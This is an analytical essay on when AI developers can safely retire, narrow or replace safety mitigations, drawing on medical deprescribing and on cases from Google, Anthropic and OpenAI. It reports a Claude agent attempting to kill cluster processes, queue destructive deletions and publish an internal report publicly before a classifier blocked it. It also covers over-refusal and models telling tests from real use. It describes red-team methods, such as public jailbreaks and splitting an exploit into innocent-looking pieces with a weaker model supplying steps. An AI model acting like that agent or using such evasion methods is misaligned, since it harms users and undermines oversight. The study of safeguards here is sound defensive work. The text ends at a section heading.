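# When it is safe to retire an AI safety mitigation as models become more capable

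## Why a safeguard can outlive its purpose, and what medicine can teach about removing one

A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Companies that build large AI models use several for each model. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, ask people to approve risky actions, and restrict who can use the strongest versions. Often a safeguard was added for an older model with different weaknesses. Once a better model arrives, an old filter may block mostly harmless requests. Nobody can recall when it last caught anything serious, and an engineer proposes switching it off.

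The engineer may well be right. Safeguards cost money, take time, and get in the way of people's ordinary work. But a filter that looks idle may be the reason nothing has gone wrong, and people inside the company can't easily tell whether it is. Doctors face a similar problem. Many of their patients take drugs prescribed years ago for good reasons, and medical researchers have run hundreds of studies on what happens when patients stop. AI developers can learn from that experience, within limits.

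### Kinds of safeguard and their costs

The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse. Developers show it examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for answers that human or automated reviewers prefer. Trained refusal needs no separate system once the model is running, so it is nearly free to operate. The drawback is over-refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the example of models that decline legitimate medical questions. The Forum also points out that this training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. Someone who can retrain the model may undo the safeguard with a few dozen harmful examples.

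A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. They diverted a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, if it touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, and they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

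Users' experiences varied widely around that average. SC Media, a security news outlet, quoted IBM researcher Valentina Palmiotti's complaint that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, reported that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. When a safeguard blocks something harmless, it is called a false positive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a later, stricter classifier produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging.

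Classifiers also use computing power, though the amount is falling fast. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers against weapons-related requests increased computing use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The newer system flags 0.05%. It uses a fortieth as much computing power as the paper's baseline design, which used about 50% more than the earlier classifiers, so a rough calculation puts the added computing use near 1%. The argument for dropping the old classifiers to save money was decent in 2025 but is much weaker now.

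Developers can also write instructions into the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. A line telling the model to add a warning to medical answers takes minutes to write and even less time to delete. But the model processes that line with every request, which takes a little extra computation, and an instruction that restrained a less capable model may make a better one needlessly cautious.

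Other safeguards depend on a person's approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. An agent that keeps stopping to ask cannot work alone for hours. Frequent prompts also cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is only weak evidence of inattention. But Anthropic hired a research vendor to slip one plainly dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers worked in a mock environment with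 nothing of their own at stake, so developers guarding their own code may do better.

Access limits restrict who may use a model or what the model may access. Anthropic sells the model underneath Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5, but only to selected organisations. This puts people outside that group at a disadvantage. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development as of August 2026. Applying for wider access is also a burden, because the developer has to check who applicants are and what they intend to do.

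### Retiring, narrowing and replacing

"Removing a safeguard" can mean retiring it (switching it off for good), narrowing it (keeping it but applying it to fewer cases), or replacing it (using a different safeguard for the same purpose). These carry different risks, and a developer needs different evidence for each.

Fable 5's biology classifier is an example of a safeguard that was narrowed. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside experts, retrained it, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content. Biology-related diversions to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still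 went to the weaker model. Anthropic gave up a safety margin made up of requests that were very likely benign, so if narrowing the classifier was a mistake, most of the protection would remain. The 85% figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through.

In Claude Code, a classifier has replaced the user as the default reviewer of each risky action for most individual and team subscribers since August 2026. Given the same dangerous commands that the paid testers saw, the classifier blocked 89%. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its user's wishes, while blocking 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic comments that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the comparison. The classifier is a large improvement for a user who had turned every prompt off, but arguably a step back for one who reads each prompt with care. The arrangement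 that a safeguard is compared with is called the comparator, and the choice of comparator can decide the answer before anyone collects data.

Retiring a safeguard leaves nothing in its place, so it requires the strongest evidence. Google's change to its default filters, covered in the next section, is closer to retirement than either of these.

### Capability, disposition and robustness

The usual argument for removing a safeguard is that the new model is better, which conflates three properties that can change independently. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, just as a locksmith can open the neighbour's front door. Disposition is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, just as the locksmith walks past that door every evening without opening it. Robustness is how well good behaviour holds when someone tries to break it, just as the locksmith refuses to open the door for a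 stranger with a sad story, a forged lease and cash.

Rising capability can remove the need for a safeguard against honest mistakes, such as an agent misjudging which files a command will delete, but it increases the need for safeguards against deliberate misuse. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block for Fable 5 because the model could do more real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want that help.

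Test results often fail to separate these properties, because testers usually test the model with its safeguards on. An outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), and Fable complied with none. That is a good result for the model and its safeguards together, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved without them. Capability measurements have the same problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or the system passed them to Opus 4.8. A developer therefore has to test the model with a classifier off before retiring that classifier.

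### Why a quiet record proves little

A year without a serious incident is weak evidence that a safeguard is unneeded, because an effective safeguard that is preventing disasters would probably produce the same record. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a year is 100% if the safeguard is unneeded and 95% if it is needed, allowing for a few failures. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability that it is unneeded at 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51%, which is only about one percentage point higher than before. The better a safeguard works, the less its clean record reveals about whether it is needed.

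*On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. Success therefore consists of things that do not happen, which makes it hard to observe. Anthropic reports that in one long session at its own offices, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped Claude both times, so these attempts would appear in a log of blocked actions but not in a log of incidents.

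Logs of blocked actions are therefore better evidence than logs of incidents, but they also have gaps. The number of blocks could fall because the model has stopped attempting those actions, or because attackers have found a way around the safeguard. Some harms are never logged, because a person who gets useful help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests before release could also miss dangerous capabilities, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Because evidence about AI risks emerges slowly, acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting can leave society exposed. A developer with an old safeguard faces both risks.

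### Deprescribing

Deprescribing is the planned, supervised reduction or stopping of a medicine that may no longer help. *Optimising Prescription of Treatment In older patients with Mild hypertension* (Carr, Kenealy and colleagues, 2026) adds that the judgement is about a particular patient and that the aim is to improve health, not just to cut the number of pills.

The term dates from 2003, and the problem behind it came from medical progress. Long-term drugs became available for illnesses whose symptoms doctors could once only relieve, people lived longer with several illnesses at once, and their prescriptions accumulated. In England, about 1.5 million people over 75 are now prescribed five or more medicines. *Trials evaluating drug discontinuation* (Kornder, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that each drug may be justified on its own while the combination causes side effects,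 interactions and medication errors.

The trials that justified starting a drug don't show whether to stop it. They often left out older people, who are now the main candidates for stopping. They also compared people who began the drug with people who did not, whereas a patient ten years into treatment is older and may react to withdrawal itself. Kornder and colleagues argue that a stopping trial has to test both whether the illness stays under control without the drug and whether stopping relieves the burden the drug imposed. Of the 103 randomised trials they reviewed, 67 had main outcomes that addressed only the illness, 21 only the drug's disadvantages, and 10 both. Like the outcomes in those 21 trials, Anthropic's 85% figure for biology addresses only the safeguard's disadvantages.

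Grede, Kuss and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Mapping the methodological diversity of published drug discontinuation studies* that clinicians who withdraw a drug act on "substantially weaker evidence" than those who start one. They found 581 studies of stopping a drug. Among those whose design they could classify, 34% assigned patients at random and 46% had no comparison group. Three quarters of the studies had fewer than 100 participants. *The Reporting and Methodological Recommendations for Observational Studies*, guidance for researchers in this field, says the evidence is weak partly because randomised stopping trials are expensive, hard to organise, and worrying to patients and doctors.

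Grede and colleagues also distinguish between drugs that relieve symptoms and drugs that prevent future harm, a distinction that applies well to AI. If a drug treats angina pain or the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, doctor and patient can stop it, see what happens, and restart it if the symptoms return. Stopping a drug that prevents strokes offers no such feedback, because a patient can't tell whether it was preventing one. A heart-failure trial described later in the report shows how badly the appearance of recovery can mislead. If developers remove an instruction that makes a model hedge its medical answers, users will notice within days, as patients would with the angina drug. Removing a classifier against biological weapons is more like stopping the stroke drug, since developers would have no similar way to tell whether it was still needed.

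### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with medicine works well when a safeguard has run for a long time, its benefit is hard to see, and keeping it has real drawbacks. Safeguards also accumulate, as medications do. Developers add them in layers, each with its own justification, and users bear the combined burden.

The comparison with medicine fails because misuse cases are not independent of each other. For most of the conditions in these trials, one patient's relapse does not make the next patient's more likely, so this year's relapse rate is a fair guide to next year's. Attackers, however, share methods. The 30 jailbreaks in the Fable test were public, so anyone could have tried them. After a safeguard is removed, misuse might stay at zero for months and then jump in a day because somebody posted a method that works. The ordinary statistics of a medical trial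 would understate that danger because they treat patients as separate cases.

AI developers also have less time than medical researchers to gather evidence. When Fable 5 launched in June, its diverted requests went to Opus 4.8; by August they went to Opus 5. A third of the stopping studies that Grede and colleagues reviewed followed patients for a year or more. An AI developer who did the same could finish with sound evidence about a model that no longer mattered much, so developers need evidence that they can gather faster or that carries over from one model to the next.

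Medicine and AI differ most in the scale of a single decision. A doctor stops one drug in one patient, watches, and can restart it before trying the same thing with anyone else. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default for whole subscription plans on a single date, although users who had set their own default kept it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A harm that affected one user in a million each week would be too rare for any clinic to notice, but across all those systems it would affect about 700 people a week.

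Developers also have far more cases to study than medical researchers do, and they can test a safeguard without letting it act on those cases, which doctors cannot do with a drug. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate by running the new classifier in shadow mode on real traffic, where it recorded what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

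## What AI developers have already withdrawn, and the evidence they gave

Four changes since 2024 are publicly documented well enough to compare. Google turned off its default filters for outside developers. Anthropic narrowed a biology classifier and, separately, deleted instructions from its chatbot's system prompt. OpenAI announced that it would relax restrictions it had placed on ChatGPT out of concern for users' mental health. (Developers have also simplified the software around their agents and revised their company-wide safety frameworks, which later sections cover.) The developers gave reasons for three of the four changes, but the supporting evidence is limited, and much of it measures something other than what happens after the safeguard is removed.

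### Google's default filters

Google sells access to its Gemini models through an API, which lets outside developers build the models into their own products. In 2024, the API had four filters that developers could adjust, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A classifier rated the probability that each prompt or answer belonged to each category as negligible, low, medium or high. By default, Google blocked anything rated medium or high.

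The filters acted on the probability that content was unsafe, without accounting for how severe the harm might be. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence. A code sample in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* asks Gemini for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter rates the answer as harassment of medium probability and medium severity, and blocks it. The sample uses the strictest setting, but the 2024 default would also have blocked an answer with a medium rating.

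Google withdrew the filters in two steps. It changed the default to "Block none" for its newer stable models in the Gemini 2.0 period, then to "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and everything after it. According to *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide from Firebase, Google's platform for app builders, the classifier still rates each answer and returns the ratings under "Block none", but returns nothing under "Off". "Block none" is therefore close to shadow mode, since a developer can count what the filter would have stopped, which isn't possible under "Off".

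Google's *Safety settings* gives a one-sentence reason, "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default", and adds that the model's default behaviour covers most uses. This claim about the model's disposition may well be right, but the documentation has no test results to support it. It doesn't report how often the old filters fired on Gemini 2.5, how many of those blocks were false positives, or whether the new model without filters produces less harmful material than the old model did with them. Google could have measured all of this during the "Block none" period, and may have the results internally.

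The claim also supports only part of the change. The filters that are now Off unless a developer sets them include one for jailbreaks. That filter was not on the 2024 list, so Google may never have had it on by default. Either way, good behaviour in ordinary use is a poor reason to leave it off, because it is not evidence of robustness. Google Cloud itself warns that Gemini models "can still generate harmful responses, especially when they're explicitly prompted".

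Google kept its built-in blocks against the worst harms, and developers cannot turn them off. Firebase describes these blocks as covering child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The protections Google gave up were mostly against offensive text, but they also included the "dangerous content" filter, whose scope includes instructions for self-harm and for obtaining illegal goods.

The default has stayed Off through the Gemini 3 models, and any developer can turn the filters back on with a few lines of code. But Google Cloud does not update the filter for a model it has already released, so a developer who turns it on a year after release gets a year-old filter. One sample on the same Google Cloud page also still labels the old medium-and-high setting as the default, so a developer who relies on it could wrongly believe a filter is running. The documentation has no figures on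 whether harmful output rose after the change. Developers who kept the default would have trouble noticing a rise, because they no longer receive ratings.

### The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic improved Fable 5's classifier by giving it new rules that spelled out the harmless uses of biology in detail, so it no longer had to divert nearly every biology question. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* called the result "a rewrite, not a removal", which seems fair. Anthropic never argued that the model itself had become safer with biology. It wrote in August 2026 that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give "significant uplift" to somebody trying to build a biological weapon.

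The published evidence is the 85% figure, which Anthropic has described in two ways. In August, Anthropic described it as a fall in all biology-related diversions to the weaker model, across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a fall in how often the classifier fires on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the August description, the fall could include dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, because it isn't limited to benign requests.

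Anthropic offered only its assurance that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous requests. The announcement includes no miss rate and no results from attempts to get past the classifier, even though Anthropic explains in it that classifiers have to withstand jailbreaks.

Anthropic's other publications from those weeks do not supply the missing evidence. Its August risk report covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July, about three weeks before the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, came out on 1 September and describes that model's biological safeguards as the same ones deployed with Fable 5. Its biology chapter measures the underlying model's capabilities, often using a version with the refusal training removed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as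 notable. Those scores are a good reason to have a biology classifier, but they don't show whether the narrower one works.

Anthropic can produce the missing kind of evidence, because it did so for cybersecurity in the same release. It loosened a safeguard there too, letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which cut interventions per Claude Code session by around 60%. This time it published the results of attempts to misuse the model under the loosened safeguard. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits, and never got a working one from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers got an exploit by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Another firm, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and extracted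 useful information on two.

There may be a good reason to say less about biology, since a detailed account of what a bioweapons classifier misses would help people trying to evade it. But a single miss rate would help them very little, and it would let outsiders judge the trade-off Anthropic made.

Since the change, Anthropic has widened access by vetting users and has kept the classifier for everyone else. Fable 5.1 still passes life-science research questions to the weaker Opus models. Scientists approved through the Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September, in partnership with the US government.

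### Instructions deleted from Claude's system prompt

Anthropic publishes the main system prompt for its chat app with each new model, so anyone can see which instructions it has removed. Many of the instructions are quick corrections for faults that training has not yet fixed. The prompt for Claude 3.7 included instructions to count letters step by step and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. Anthropic left both out of the prompt for Claude 4 in 2025. Without the counting instruction, the new model correctly answered how many Rs are in "strawberry", a question that chatbots used to get wrong.

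The simplest removal test is to delete the line and then ask the question it was meant to address, as was done here. One question is a tiny sample, but miscounting a letter is harmless, so the test was about as large as it needed to be.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, listed three later deletions in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). Anthropic dropped a reminder that Donald Trump is the US president, a rule against acting out gestures between asterisks, and a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The obvious explanation for the first deletion is that the new model's reliable knowledge ran to January 2026 and so included the inauguration. Willison could only guess that Anthropic dropped the two style rules because the new model no longer misbehaved in those ways.

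If that guess was right, the improvement did not carry over to every Anthropic model. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reported in September that the prompt for Fable 5.1 contained the rule against "genuinely" and the other two words. This suggests that a developer should repeat the test for each new model, since a fault that one model has lost can turn up in another. It doesn't prove that the April deletion was a mistake, because Fable belongs to a different line of models from Opus.

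A third deletion, in Fable 5.1's prompt, had more to do with safety. Anthropic removed rules that had told Claude not to thank users for reaching out, invite them to keep talking, or keep repeating that it was willing to talk. The rules were meant to discourage emotional dependence. Some evidence suggests the model needed them less. In the system card, Anthropic reports that reviewers found it less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. But the reviewers were reading conversations about disordered eating, and the passage does not mention the deleted rules.

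A line that disappears from Anthropic's published prompts may also have moved somewhere else, so outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic has withdrawn it. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after one warning, and the published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this. When Willison asked the model about it, it described detailed rules for ending conversations as part of a separate block of instructions that Anthropic does not publish. A model's account of its own instructions is shaky evidence that the rules moved.

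Over the same period, the safety instructions mostly grew. The April prompt had a much longer section on child safety, including an instruction that once Claude has refused a request on those grounds, it should treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution. It also had a new rule against giving specific diet or exercise numbers to people who show signs of disordered eating. The September prompt added a rule against dosing and timing advice for illegal drugs, but still allowed Claude to explain overdose signs and dangerous combinations.

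Anthropic's own tests help to explain this. The system card has results for Fable 5.1 with and without the chat app's system prompt. In the long-conversation tests, a simulated user tries to steer the model gradually towards something harmful.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Without the system prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests that got a harmless response | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Long conversations on child safety, handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
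| Long conversations on suicide and self-harm, handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations on election integrity, handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |
| Harmless single requests that the model refused | 0% | 0.34% |

The self-harm scores have wide margins of error (±14 points without the prompt, ±7 with it), but the gap between them is too large to be explained by chance. The election scores differ by less than their margins of error. Refusing about one harmless request in 300 seems a small drawback given the other results.

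On harmful single requests, Fable 5.1 needed its prompt more than older models did. Without a prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of these requests and Opus 5 to 96.34%, both better than Fable 5.1. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. For instance, Fable 5.1 would decline to name an injection dose but then explain in detail how to make the injection safer. The new drug rule seems aimed at such answers. Anthropic grades them strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Even so, a developer would have been wrong to assume here that the stronger model could manage with fewer instructions.

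These results compare the whole prompt with no prompt, so they can't show which lines have an effect. Perhaps three sentences account for most of the improvement on self-harm and the developer could remove the rest. Testing this would require deleting one instruction at a time and rerunning the same conversations.

### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI's case involves two restrictions, the older of which banned erotic uses of its models. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of a New York Times essay, the former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler recalls that one analysis had found more than 30% of players' conversations to be "explicitly lewd". Adler writes that staff worried about how intensely users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself, and that OpenAI had no tools for managing that attachment safely. The newer restriction dates from 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT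 more cautious with everyone after reports that users in crisis had harmed themselves and others.

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that OpenAI would relax both restrictions in most cases. He wrote that it could do so safely now that it had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*). ChatGPT would be able to act like a friend if the user wanted that, and from around December it would write erotica for verified adults. Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He later clarified that OpenAI was not dropping its guardrails for people in crisis (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

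Keegan pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that the announcement came little more than a month after Altman presented a 120-day plan for new protections.

OpenAI published its evidence 13 days after the announcement, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes a 3 October update made with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common across several kinds of sensitive conversation. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The reviewers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

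OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports larger improvements on two tests. Between the August and October versions of the model, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental-health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. But OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the August model was bound to score badly. The 65% improvement on real traffic is a better guide to what users experienced. The addendum also reports that the share of acceptable answers to known jailbreaks aimed at sexual content rose from 95.4% to 96.9%.

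None of this evidence tests the change that Altman announced. OpenAI compared an older ChatGPT with a newer one, and neither was the relaxed version. This gap matters more because the clinicians used GPT-4o for comparison, and Altman had promised a ChatGPT that behaved more like what people had liked about 4o. Perhaps OpenAI could bring back 4o's warmth without its failures, but it needed to test that, and the published results don't address it.

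OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, 0.15% is 150,000 people. OpenAI cautioned that conversations this rare are hard to measure and that its estimates could change materially. Adler, quoted in the newsletter Deepfake Watch, objected that OpenAI gave no figures for earlier months. Without them, a single month's rate cannot show whether a problem had shrunk, as Altman had claimed.

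OpenAI missed the December date for erotica and, in March 2026, delayed it again, saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Advisers had warned of unhealthy emotional attachment and of harms including suicide. Errors in age checks could also have let millions of minors through, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

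OpenAI's explanation was partly that it wanted to concentrate on other products, TechSpot reported. The company also said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Adler gives emotional attachment as the reason for the original ban, so OpenAI should have done this research before the October announcement.

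It is harder for outsiders to tell what became of the other restrictions, because Altman's post did not list the ones OpenAI meant to relax. OpenAI has meanwhile kept adding protections, including what it calls safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over time.

### The four cases by type of evidence

Anthropic's prompt tests are the strongest evidence in the group because they are the only published results here that measure how the model behaves with a safeguard switched off. However, the tests switch off every instruction at once.

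| Case | Reason given | Evidence that the safeguard was a burden | Evidence on behaviour after the change | Evidence on resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's default filters | The model's "inherent safety" | None in the documentation | None in the documentation | None in the documentation |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | A more precise classifier | About 85% fewer diversions in testing | A statement that it would "still generally trigger" | None for biology; outside attack tests for cybersecurity |
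| Claude's system prompt | None; outsiders inferred that newer models needed fewer corrections | 0.34% of harmless requests refused with the whole prompt | One outside check on counting letters; tests of the whole prompt against no prompt | Simulated users steering towards harm, for the whole prompt only |
| ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions | Milder problems and new tools | Altman's statement that many users found ChatGPT less useful | Tests of an improved model, but not of the relaxed version | Known jailbreaks, but not against the relaxed version |

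## State what the new model does that makes the safeguard unnecessary

Google's reason for leaving its filters off was "the model's inherent safety". No test could disprove that, because Google named neither a harm nor a way to measure it. Before retiring a safeguard, a developer should write down a claim that a test could disprove. The claim has to state which harm the safeguard prevents, what improvement in the model now prevents that harm, what measurement would show this, and what the result will be compared with.

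Google could have written that reviewers would find no more harassing text in a million ordinary answers from Gemini 2.5 with the harassment filter off than in a million from its 2024 model with the filter on. That may well be true, but a test could refute it. Because the claim covers only ordinary answers, it also wouldn't justify leaving the jailbreak filter off.

A claim like this applies to only one model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers make a new safety argument whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Any claim that a safeguard can be retired also needs a new argument for each such model.

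### A confirmation step for actions nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, suggests that users could confirm an agent's hard-to-reverse actions before it takes them. Suppose a company's agent attempts 1,000,000 irreversible actions a week, such as deleting databases and sending payments, and a person has to confirm each one. Last year's model chose the wrong action once in 2,000 times, and the confirmation step caught 80% of those errors. The new model errs once in 50,000 times. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

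| Arrangement | Wrong actions attempted per week | Caught by the step | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the step | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| New model with the step | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| New model without the step | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Removing the step on the new model results in five times as many wrong actions as keeping it. Removal looks safe when compared with last year's arrangement because wrong actions still fall from 100 a week to 20.

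There is a decent case for comparing the new model with last year's system. Customers lived with 100 wrong actions a week and presumably thought the agent worth having. Without the step, they would see 20 a week and avoid a million interruptions. The standard is also easy to apply. Removal passes if the new model's error rate is below the old error rate multiplied by the share of errors the step missed. Here that threshold is 1/2,000 × 0.2, or one in 10,000, and the new model's error rate is well below it.

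The company gets the new model whether or not it removes the step. If it keeps the step, wrong actions fall from 100 a week to 4. Removing the step lets through 16 more a week, or about 830 a year, but a comparison with last year doesn't show this increase because the total still falls to 20 a week. A company that relied on this comparison at every release could drop another safeguard each time its model improved, and its customers might never be much safer than they were at the start.

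Comparing the new model's errors with and without the step has the opposite problem, because it can justify keeping a safeguard forever. If the step catches 80% of errors, removing it always multiplies the harm by five, however good the model becomes. For a model that erred once in 50 million times, removing the step would mean one wrong action every year instead of one every five years. The company should therefore compare numbers of errors instead of ratios, and weigh the difference against the time people spend on confirmations. Last year it took 2,500 confirmations to prevent one wrong action, and this year it takes 62,500. If each confirmation takes five seconds, preventing one error now takes about 87 hours of people's time, up from three and a half.

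Eighty-seven hours is far too long to save somebody's draft slides, but well worth it to save a hospital's patient records. Keeping the step is still the better comparison, because the company is choosing between keeping it and removing it. Last year's total is useful mainly as an upper limit. The claim could then read: "The new model errs at most once in 50,000 irreversible actions. At the present volume, removing the confirmation step will let through at most 16 more wrong actions a week than keeping it, and we accept that to save our customers about 1,400 hours."

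This claim depends on the catch rate and the number of actions, and both could easily change. The company measured the 80% catch rate on the old model, whose errors were more common and perhaps more obvious. Among Anthropic's paid testers, only 13.6% rejected the dangerous command. If the step caught only that share of the new model's errors, about 17 wrong actions a week would get through, compared with 20 without it, so the step would hardly be worth having. The number of actions could rise because people give more work to an agent they trust. At five million irreversible actions a week, the new model without the step would make 100 errors, as many as got through last year.

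### Safeguards that make up for a weakness

The confirmation step in this example guards against honest mistakes, so a model that makes fewer of them can replace part of what the step does. Anthropic's engineers have described several such replacements in their agent harnesses, the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". They added context resets, which cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a written handover from the last one. The resets made each run slower and more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so the engineers removed the resets, which Anthropic said had become "dead weight".

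Benchmark results in the same guide fit this explanation. On a web-research test where models could summarise their own earlier work to save space, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had to do so, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. The reason for removing the resets was specific enough to test. Anyone can run a long job without resets and check that the new model mostly doesn't stop early, as the old one did.

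Other parts were harder to remove. An engineer at Anthropic had built a harness with three agents. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program looking for bugs. Building a tool for making retro video games cost more than 20 times as much with the harness as with a single agent, but the harness produced a working game, while the single agent's game ignored the player's controls.

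The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once. It performed worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the result. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped making the generator work on one feature at a time, because the new model could probably keep a long build coherent by itself. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built programs with fewer features.

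The evaluator was worth keeping only for some tasks. Opus 4.5's builds were close to the limit of what that model could do alone, and the evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout them. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, and on those the evaluator only added overhead. It still helped with the parts of a build that were near the limit of Opus 4.6's ability.

This suggests narrowing the confirmation step before retiring it. Suppose 15 of the new model's 20 weekly errors fall among the 5% of actions that are unusually large or unfamiliar. If people confirmed only those 50,000 actions and still caught 80% of the errors among them, they would stop 12 wrong actions and let 8 through. Customers would face 95% fewer interruptions, and wrong actions would rise by 4 a week, compared with 16 if the step were removed entirely.

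All these parts served performance rather than safety, which made the experiments much easier. As with the angina drug, a mistaken removal is soon obvious, because the game stops working. The evidence is mostly one engineer's judgement of how the finished programs looked and worked, which is enough for a game maker but not for payments.

### Safeguards that block misuse

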